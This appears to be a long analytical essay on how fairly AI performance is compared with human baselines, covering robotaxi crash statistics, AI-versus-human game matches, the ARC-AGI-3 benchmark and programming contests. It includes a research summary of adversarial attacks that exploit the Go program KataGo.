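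Waymo's best reply to the objection about empty seats is its airbag record, because airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less frequent than the benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries, and crashes that set off one in the Waymo itself were 95% less frequent. An empty car that injures nobody also still benefits the public, unless robotaxis add so much traffic that they cause more crashes overall.

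Finally, when a Waymo car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it can contact a remote worker, who provides information while the software continues to drive. Waymo cites an outside audit of this arrangement to support calling its cars autonomous. Still, the crash record measures the software and the human staff together. Waymo's comparison doesn't report how often its cars request help or how many crashes the answers prevent, so it doesn't show how the software would do alone. This makes little difference to a passenger or a regulator, since the staff are part of every trip, but it matters for the claim that AI alone drives better than people.

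The federal data put remote assistance and remote driving in one category. Cruise filed its driverless crashes under that category, while Waymo listed no operator for its own. Jang found that a researcher who selected only crashes with no listed operator would get 455 crashes from Waymo and one from any other company. A result that appears to describe driverless cars in general could therefore be based almost entirely on Waymo's crashes.

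### How many miles before anyone can count deaths?

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are too rare for quick comparisons. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is *r*, the probability of no deaths in *m* miles is:

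P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

The fleet has good evidence once a driver at the human rate would get this far without a death only 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives:

m = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million required. At the pace of over 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in March, its cars would have reached that total within days of the end of June. But the formula applies only to a fleet with no deaths, so 275 million miles is no longer enough once a fatal crash has happened.

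Waymo's record includes a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found none in the federal reports up to December 2024. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it, because the human rate also includes drivers who were hit while stopped. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. Its category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, apart from any still listed as unknown.

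The same reasoning gives the distance needed when there have been fatal crashes. If there has been one, for example, the cars must have driven far enough that, at the human rate of fatal crashes, the chance of one or none would be only 5%.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
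| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The last column uses a better-matched human rate. Kalra and Paddock's figure counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways. A fatal crash often involves several vehicles, so the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile is higher than the number of deaths per mile. The IIHS study lists 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, 271.3 million miles would be enough with one fatal crash, slightly too few with two and clearly too few with three.

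Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its evidence on injuries is much stronger, but Scanlon and colleagues warn that a given percentage reduction in minor crashes doesn't imply the same reduction in deaths, because the causes differ. A system could eliminate collisions at junctions without preventing high-speed drivers from hitting it from behind. These limits don't settle whether such cars should be allowed on the road before the evidence on deaths is complete.

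### Tesla's supervised and driverless miles

Tesla's figures are an example of a comparison that mixes stages. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches and takes over when necessary. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of the company, Tesla says the system has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

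The mismatch is between a person working with an AI and people in general. When an owner brakes before the software hits something, the mile still counts as crash-free for the software. This makes the AI look safer than it is. We don't know by how much, because a crash that an owner prevents leaves no crash report. The claim could be accurate about owners who use the system and still be weak evidence of how the car would do alone.

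Road type can distort the figure as well. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. Suppose major collisions happen once per million miles on highways and three times per million on other roads. A driver who did 42% of their miles off highways would have 1.84 collisions per million miles, while one who did 70% would have 2.40. The first would look 23% safer without driving any better. This effect is much too small to explain a ninefold difference, but it also favors the AI if the human average includes more city driving.

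The same shift makes Tesla look worse when critics compare one year with the next. In this example, going from 36% to 42% raises the collision rate by 7% with no change in driving quality. This could explain part of the deterioration Motorhead describes. Reports of individual deaths are also hard to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more such cases in federal records, but a rate can't be calculated without the miles driven, and redactions in the records limit what outsiders can learn about what the system did.

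Tesla's robotaxis began service with a safety monitor in the car, an employee who could intervene. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with one crash every 500,000 miles for the average American and concluded that the robotaxis crashed about eight times as often. Electrek put the figure at nine times and noted that a monitor was on board for all of the reported miles.

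The monitor makes the AI look safer than it is, because without one there would probably have been more crashes. But the human figure of one crash every 500,000 miles makes human drivers look safer too. It is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, which counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. Counting each vehicle, as the robotaxi figure does, gives one every 300,000 miles or so. Teoh and colleagues found almost the same human rate on Austin's surface streets, 3.48 per million miles. Compared with either rate, the robotaxis crashed about five times as often.

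Even five times may be too high, because police would never have heard about some of the 14 crashes. If only 22% were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS study, about three would remain, and the robotaxis' crash rate would be close to the human one. That share is probably too low for Tesla, since NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, which removed many trivial incidents. Electrek instead added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figure, which gives one human crash every 200,000 miles and makes the robotaxis between three and four times worse. This early record doesn't support the claim that Tesla's supervised robotaxis were safer than human drivers, but "eight times worse" is also unreliable.

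Tesla later removed the monitors from some cars. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company announced a clean record for these cars in July 2026. The comparison now involves driverless cars in the field, but its outcome is undefined because Tesla can decide which incidents are notable. The distance is also short. At the human rate for Austin's surface streets, an average driver would have about 1.3 police-reported crashes in 380,000 miles, with a 27% chance of having none and a 58% chance of having no injury crash. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 2.1 million miles without an injury crash to show that it did better than Austin's drivers.

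Tesla may have passed that distance since then. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports over 1 million unsupervised miles by 3 September. At the start of December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that Tesla didn't make clear whether these included supervised driving. If only 2 million of those miles were driverless, dividing the driverless crashes by all 10 million would make the crash rate look like a fifth of its true value.

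Crash counts can also mix testing with driverless service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of Tesla's newest robotaxi, whose passenger version has no steering wheel or pedals. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* explains that only four of the eight crashes happened during driverless service, all at about 8 kilometres per hour or less. The two that caused injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver on board. Attributing all eight to the driverless service therefore understates the AI's safety. Calculating a crash rate for that service would also require the number of miles its cars drove.

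### Takeovers and simulated crashes

Companies that test self-driving cars with safety drivers usually count how often the drivers take over. California long required companies to report these takeovers, and people often treat the miles between them as a measure of safety. Comparing takeovers with human crashes usually makes the AI look less safe than it is, because a takeover is only a possible mistake by a prototype, and cautious safety drivers intervene in many situations that would have ended harmlessly.

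The number of times a human takes over from a self-driving car doesn't show how often the car would crash on its own. Suppose a human takes over every 10,000 miles, and one in a hundred of those takeovers prevents a crash. The car alone would crash once every million miles. People crash about once every 300,000 miles, so comparing takeovers with human crashes would make the car look 30 times worse than people, when it would actually crash less than a third as often. If half the takeovers prevented a crash, the car would be 15 times worse. A company can also improve its count by testing on easier roads. There is no human baseline either, since nobody records how often a passenger would have liked to take over from a human driver.

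Counting only the crashes that happen under supervision has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the crashes the supervisor prevented. Scanlon and colleagues consider such records inappropriate for drawing conclusions about driverless safety. Teoh and colleagues avoided one source of undercounting by attributing a crash to the automation even when a supervisor had switched it off at the last moment to try to avoid the collision.

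Simulators let researchers study dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but studies that use them often compare an AI in the laboratory with people in the field. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation could bias this comparison in either direction, depending on whether its traffic was harder or easier than real traffic, but a thousandfold gap is too large to blame on that alone. The result is a good reason to keep this system off public roads, but it is very weak evidence about Waymo, which uses different software and has been corrected over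 years of ordinary service.

Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This comparison favors the AI because it includes only cases in which people had already failed. Human drivers score zero by design, and the test leaves out the many dangerous moments they handled well. It also can't detect crashes that the software would cause where a person would not. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases had the same weakness, since a test can't detect false alarms if all the patients are seriously ill.

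A stricter comparison uses a simulated driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The stages match when the software and the model face the same simulated emergency, because both are in the laboratory. Their preparation still differs, since no real person stays that alert for a whole year of driving. The comparison therefore understates how well the AI would do as a replacement for ordinary drivers, and software that did slightly worse than NIEON could still prevent many crashes on real roads. It is a better test of whether the software reacts as well as a person can, provided the model's reaction times are accurate. Waymo says it can't easily turn NIEON into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

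## What do AI victories over human players show?

An AI victory shows that the system can beat human players with that level of preparation under the conditions of that match. It is weaker evidence that the system would keep winning after its opponents had studied it, and even weaker evidence that it has the general abilities people use to play.

Games avoid the reporting problems that complicate comparisons of driving, since the score shows who won. But people wrote the rules of most games for human players. The rules of chess don't limit how many positions a player may examine each second, because no person could examine enough for a limit to matter.

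### Seven ways for a match to be unfair

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) sorted the usual complaints about matches between AI and human players into seven dimensions of fairness, each of which has come up in a well-known contest.

| Dimension | Contest | Difference between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Input | AlphaStar against StarCraft II professionals, 2019 | The program could view the whole map at once, while people see one screen of it |
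| Output | OpenAI Five against Dota 2 teams, 2018–19 | The program named an action and a target, while people press keys and aim a mouse |
| Experience | TD-Gammon against backgammon champion Bill Robertie, early 1990s | The program had played itself about 1.5 million times |
| Knowledge | Deep Blue against chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | The program could look up openings and endgames in a database |
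| Compute | AlphaGo against Go champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | The program played out possible continuations, while Lee could not use a spare board |
| Psychological | AlphaGo against Go champion Ke Jie, 2017 | Only Ke could feel pressure |
| Common sense | Atari video games | People already know that coins are worth collecting and fire is worth avoiding |

The last difference favours people, and most of the others favour the AI. Players treat several of these differences as skill when both sides are human. A chess player who remembers more openings or stays calmer gets credit for it, so it isn't obvious that a machine should lose credit for the same thing.

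Canaan and colleagues conclude that no comparison between a person and an AI is completely fair. Removing every difference would require an AI with a human body and a human past. Compromises also have no natural stopping point. If people may use databases and spare boards to catch up, they could eventually use the program itself, and the same software would be choosing both sides' moves. Developers who had to give up every technique that seems like mere calculation would have none left, because everything a computer does is calculation.

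This argument works against the inference Canaan and colleagues had in mind, from winning a game to having human-level intelligence, but they don't think it makes game results worthless. A natural reply is that a match only has to be fair in the ways that matter to the claim it is meant to support. On this view, a difference between the players is relevant if it could have produced the win even if the claim were false. For example, a human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, but that can't explain why AlphaGo won, so it doesn't affect the claim that AlphaGo played better Go than Lee. A StarCraft program that controls dozens of units with perfect precision, however, could win with a mediocre plan, so its victory is poor evidence of better strategy.

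*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment with the fighting game *Blade & Soul*. The developers delayed the AI's decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, the typical reaction time of the game's professionals, and gave both sides the same type of character and the same skills. With reaction speeds roughly equal, an aggressive version of the AI won 11 of its 12 games against professionals, but a balanced version won 5 of 12 and a defensive one 5 of 10.

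A weakness of the reply is that narrow claims are easy to support but rarely interesting. Deep Blue did win a six-game match, whatever one thinks of the conditions. But people wanted to know whether it would win again, which depended on how much its opponents could learn about it.

### The advantage of first contact

Professional players prepare by studying their opponents' earlier games, and this preparation is a large part of what makes competitive chess or Go a mature profession. Developers may have trained a new AI on thousands of human games, while its human opponents have never seen it play. A first match therefore compares a prepared AI with people who can't use one of their main strengths, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

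Kasparov raised this objection in 1997, after losing his second match against Deep Blue 3½–2½. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, and he argued that IBM should have let him see the new version's games in advance. IBM's team had concentrated its opening preparation on positions it expected from Kasparov, but by the team's own account, quoted by Canaan and colleagues, none of the preparation specific to him came up. So that preparation probably didn't decide the match, though Kasparov's unfamiliarity with the new version still could have.

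The six games of the 1997 match were also too few to show which side was stronger. Three were draws, and if two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. IBM turned down a rematch and retired the machine, so nobody learned whether practice would have helped Kasparov. Chess programs have since improved so much that they are now clearly stronger than the best human players.

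OpenAI Five is a better test, because OpenAI changed the conditions several times and eventually let the public play. The system controlled all five members of a team in Dota 2, a fast battle game. In 2018 it beat a team of semi-professionals under simplified rules, in which both sides chose from a short list of characters, nobody could fight a powerful monster called Roshan, and each player had an indestructible courier to carry items. After players complained, OpenAI kept the short list but dropped most of the other restrictions, and the system lost to professionals that August. In April 2019 a new version beat OG, the reigning world champions.

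OpenAI then opened the system to anyone for four days. It won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten straight only about once in a thousand tries, so these players had probably found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. The average win rate reflects games against a public that mostly hadn't found it. The ten losses are better evidence of how the system would do in a season of professional play, with prize money for beating it.

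Google DeepMind's AlphaStar changed in a similar way. It beat two StarCraft II professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. Critics objected that it could see the whole map and could control many units at once better than any human could. DeepMind then built a version that had to move a camera around the map as people do, and MaNa beat it in a live match.

AlphaStar may have lost because of the camera, but two other things had also changed. MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times, and DeepMind described the new version as a prototype with only seven days of training. Either of these, or one bad game, could also explain the loss, so it doesn't show that the wide view was responsible for the earlier wins.

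The revised system, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2019, answered most of the original complaints. It used the camera view and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Even with these limits, it reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's public server. However, it played anonymously, which prevented people from treating it differently from a human opponent but also from studying it, so it kept the advantage of being unfamiliar to them.

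### Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

The longest test of practice against a strong program comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any professional. Their program, which ordinary amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

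Its method was simple enough for people to learn. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring while playing elsewhere to keep the position complicated. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until the stones can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, studied the method and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help during play.

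No human professional would keep losing to this trick, because even a beginner can see the danger once someone points it out. The weakness had not shown up in KataGo's games against people who played normally. People had taken its record in those games as evidence that it could beat any opponent, when the record only supported that claim for unprepared ones.

But the attack also benefited from a mismatch, because Wang and colleagues' program could practise indefinitely against a fixed copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. No human champion has to play under those conditions. A fairer contest would let both sides adapt between games, which for KataGo means letting its developers retrain it.

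They did retrain it on positions from such games, and the original attack became much less effective. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine and Gleave, tested this repair and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different design. The repairs made the weakness harder to find but did not remove it. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the repaired program, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

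### Beginners, record holders and other machines

Many game results compare an AI's score with a recorded human baseline rather than with a live opponent, so the choice of baseline can matter more than the AI's performance. A well-known early example is a DeepMind system that learned 49 Atari games from the screen. In a 2015 *Nature* paper, DeepMind reported that the system played 29 of them at human level or better, which it defined as at least 75% of a professional games tester's score. The tester had practised each game for about two hours and then played for up to five minutes at a time.

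Scores on this benchmark run from 0% for random play to 100% for the human baseline:

normalised score = (AI − random) ÷ (human − random)

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and the AI 401.2.

(401.2 − 1.7) ÷ (31.8 − 1.7) = 1,327%

People have reached 864, the highest score the game allows. With that as the human baseline, the same AI result falls to 46%. Marin Toromanoff and colleagues argued in 2019 that claims of superhuman Atari play should use such records as the baseline.

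Records have the opposite bias. A record holder may have practised one game for years, is the best of everyone who tried, and doesn't have to stop after five minutes. The record is therefore a reasonable baseline for the claim that an AI plays better than anybody. The tester's score is a reasonable baseline for the claim that it plays better than someone who has just learned the game, and this was the only one of the two claims supported when DeepMind's Agent57 had, by 2020, beaten the standard human baseline on all 57 games in an expanded set.

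Newer tests involve the same choice. According to *VISTA* (2026), 106 people recruited online for the AI GameStore benchmark each played ten games, with two minutes per game. *VISTA* sets the median person's score at 100. A model that scores 120 has therefore beaten what a typical person achieves in their first two minutes, which in some games is barely enough time to learn the controls.

A baseline can be mismatched even when it is another machine. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, had beaten Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory, no book of openings, and exactly one minute for every move, which prevented it from spending longer on difficult positions as its developers had designed it to do.

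DeepMind published a revised match a year later. Stockfish had far more memory and could divide up three hours of thinking time as it chose. This time AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. Counting a draw as half a point, its score fell from 64% to 57.5%. On the Elo scale that chess uses for ratings, a score of *s* corresponds to this lead:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(s ÷ (1 − s))

AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 points to about 52. The better conditions for Stockfish may not explain the whole drop, since the two matches differed in other ways and the first had only 100 games. The critics were right that the first match had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but the lead did not vanish in the second. DeepMind also reported clear wins over a newer Stockfish and over a version with a strong opening book. Stockfish was the incumbent, with years of public testing and correction behind it, but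 the conditions of the first match kept it from making full use of that maturity.

### Drones and table tennis

Physical contests limit some of a computer's advantages because a robot has to obey the same physics as a person. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their racing drone, Swift, had beaten three human champions on an indoor course. The pilots had a week to practise on the track and flew drones of the same design. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

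Fifteen wins alone would be weak evidence, since an equal opponent would do at least that well about 21% of the time, but the race times strengthen it. Each side still had some advantages. Swift reacted faster and could sense its own acceleration, which the pilots couldn't feel from the ground. But its camera delivered 30 images a second, compared with 120 for theirs, and it couldn't recover from a collision as a pilot sometimes can. The researchers had also chosen the building, the lighting and the track, so Swift won under laboratory conditions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions at a public competition in Abu Dhabi, on a course that its team didn't control. Those conditions were closer to the ones in which the pilots normally compete.

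A table tennis robot that Google DeepMind presented in 2024 shows how much results depend on the opponents' skill. It won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played, including every match against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against advanced ones. The robot couldn't serve, so the people always did. Stronger players noticed that it struggled with backspin and used this against it. DeepMind's description of the robot as a human-level amateur was fair because it specified the level of play.

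### Games that nobody has seen before

One way to deal with unequal experience is to make the game new to both sides. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games designed for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects, to reduce the benefit of general knowledge. Even so, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded players thinking aloud, highlights their use of prior knowledge.

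ARC Prize took more care over its human baseline than most benchmark builders. Its preview had collected data from people who played online, but the foundation could not be sure that their first recorded game was their first, so it decided not to use those data for scoring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, for the full release, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game, and about ten people tried each game.

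An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and beating the baseline earns a small bonus.

The foundation announced that people could solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Those figures measure different things, because a game entered the benchmark if at least two people solved it. The 100% therefore means that somebody in a group of about ten could solve each game. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people solved the 25 public games, which the foundation made easier than the rest, in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved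 another.

The human baseline for each level is also the median among people who completed that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the 42% solve rate makes its estimate believable. The gap at launch was real, since 48% is still far above 1%, but it was about half as large as the announcement suggested.

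Part of the rest came from how the foundation ran the models. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it the game state and controls what it remembers. In the version OpenAI examined, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. A person playing this way would have to work out the game again from brief notes every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

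The foundation had a good reason to use a plain harness, because engineers can build so much knowledge of the games into the software that the score measures the engineers' ingenuity. One early harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, the game that only two of fourteen people had solved. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 99% with a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program and test them. But they used public games that any developer could study. When a game's score was weak, they also reran it with another model and kept the better result, whereas the people had one attempt.

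The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report them along with the cost. This distinction is sensible. Letting a model remember its own thoughts is one of those general settings, and it makes the test conditions closer to those the human players had.

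The AI has now overtaken the human baseline under those conditions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, using a harness that preserved its reasoning, scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, which developers can't inspect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median excludes people who failed the level, so a comparison with a typical person would favour Astra even more.

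| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for the last two models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. Even Astra's 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and the semi-private games are harder for both people and AI.

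Coverage of the launch introduced a new mismatch. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including one from Constantin's own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had used the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in about two months.

The format of the games may also have held earlier models back. People saw coloured pictures, while models received each frame as text. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment that rebuilt five of the public games using short strings of characters instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test at launch, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The rebuilt games couldn't reproduce spatial puzzles, so they were probably easier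 in other ways too. Still, the result suggests that some early failures had more to do with reading a grid than with discovering rules.

One reservation about the recent scores is that a type of game rarely stays new once it is famous. The foundation believes that developers' training had already covered its two earlier benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally, because a Gemini model used their colour codes without being told them. Models released since March could likewise have practised on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, whereas the human players came to it without practice. Nobody has shown that this explains Astra's score, and the hidden games differ from the public ones, but the machine's side may have regained, in a new form, its earlier advantage of being better prepared for a first encounter.

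The other reservation is that the score leaves out cost, because it counts actions and not the thinking between them. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The human players were typically paid $130 for a session and tried about nine games in it, so each attempt cost around $14, plus $5 if they solved the game.

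## Does AI outperform human programmers?

The best AI systems now beat the strongest human programmers in contests. It is harder to say whether they do a programmer's job better, because most studies of working programmers compare those who use AI with those who don't, rather than comparing AI with people. The studies' results range from a 19% slowdown to nearly three times as much activity.

### Contests and their conditions

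A programming contest gives everyone the same problems and judges their solutions automatically. Contests are the field setting for competitive programmers, so a claim that AI wins contests rests on a matched comparison. As evidence about a programmer's job, though, a contest result is much closer to laboratory performance, because the organisers specify each problem completely and nobody has to maintain the winning code afterwards.

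In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites individual programmers to its World Tour Finals, which have two divisions. Contestants in the heuristic division work on one open-ended problem where a better score is nearly always possible, while those in the algorithm division must find exact solutions to mathematically hard problems.

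| Contest | Time allowed | Best human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC finals, 2025 | 5 hours | 11 of 12 problems | OpenAI 12, Google DeepMind 10 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | First, about 9.5% ahead | OpenAI second |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Two days | Behind the AI | OpenAI first |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 7 hours | 4,300 points | OpenAI 8,300 points |

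At the ICPC, OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first submission for each and the hardest on its ninth, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. The contest adds 20 minutes to a team's total time for each rejected attempt at a problem it later solves, so eight rejections would have added 160 minutes. This penalty would not have put the system behind any human team, because teams rank first by the number of problems they solve and no human team solved all 12. Willison (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely and started ten minutes late. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it solved ten problems in a combined time of 677 minutes, enough for second place.

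The judge counts only submissions, but a system may try many more programs than it submits. Willison reports that OpenAI's models could run code, though they had no internet access. They could therefore write, test and discard many programs before submitting one, while three students at one keyboard have time for only a few. Extra attempts can matter a lot. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, an OpenAI system placed in the 49th percentile with 50 submissions per problem, but passed the gold medal threshold when allowed 10,000. In 2025, a newer system beat all but five of the 330 students under the same limits they had.

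Computing power is the least documented condition. Entrants in AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final had identical hardware and had to wait five minutes between submissions, according to PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed (for now)* (2025). The hardware rule presumably covered the submitted programs, since a large reasoning model won't run on a contestant's machine. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who described the next year's system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that lets it use more computation during the contest, but didn't say how much.

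Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced that its agent had won an earlier AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people using $1,300 of computing. That cost doesn't change who won, but anyone choosing between a program and a person would want to know it.

Even so, the 2026 victories are hard to explain away. In the algorithm final, OpenAI's system had no internet access and solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. One of the five problems took it about three hours and several failed attempts. For the heuristic final, the organisers chose a problem designed to favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). But the break in submissions from 22:00 to 08:00, listed in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), may have helped the AI. If it could keep working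 overnight, it gained ten hours that its opponents needed for sleep.

### How the time limit can change the winner

OpenAI's model led the 2025 heuristic final for most of its ten hours. Then Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it and won by 9.5% in final score, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model could easily have won a shorter contest.

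METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had found a similar reversal in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as human experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

The agents tried ideas very quickly but soon stopped improving, whereas human experts needed hours to understand the problem and then kept making progress. Starting over helps an agent that has been unlucky, but the agent loses what it learned in the previous attempt. A two-hour limit therefore measured mostly how quickly each side began to make progress, and would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether AI could take over a month-long project.

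Extra time no longer reliably gives people an advantage over AI. After the two-day final in 2026, Dębiak's rough guess was that the human finalists could have caught up with the AI only by working for several extra days or longer, but he cautioned that nobody could forecast this with confidence.

### Choosing the next experiment

Contest problems have a known kind of answer, but much of the skill in research lies in deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with eight unpublished machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

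The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours overall. Since the same agent does the coding for both people and models, the test measures experimental judgement and can't show whether a model codes better than the experts.

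Jaffe and Sherburn score efficiency as a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours, at the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This means it reached comparable scores with less than half the computing, not that its results were 2.3 times as good.

The way the ratio is calculated can also make a small lead look large. The two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores and count the weaker run as taking the full 40 hours. Suppose an expert reaches their best score at hour 25, and the model reaches that score at hour 20 and then goes slightly higher. The multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, although the model got there only five hours sooner. The rule works the same way when the expert finishes ahead, so it isn't biased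 towards AI.

The human baseline was strong. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, whereas the model's figure is an average of six runs per task. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert would have been bigger.

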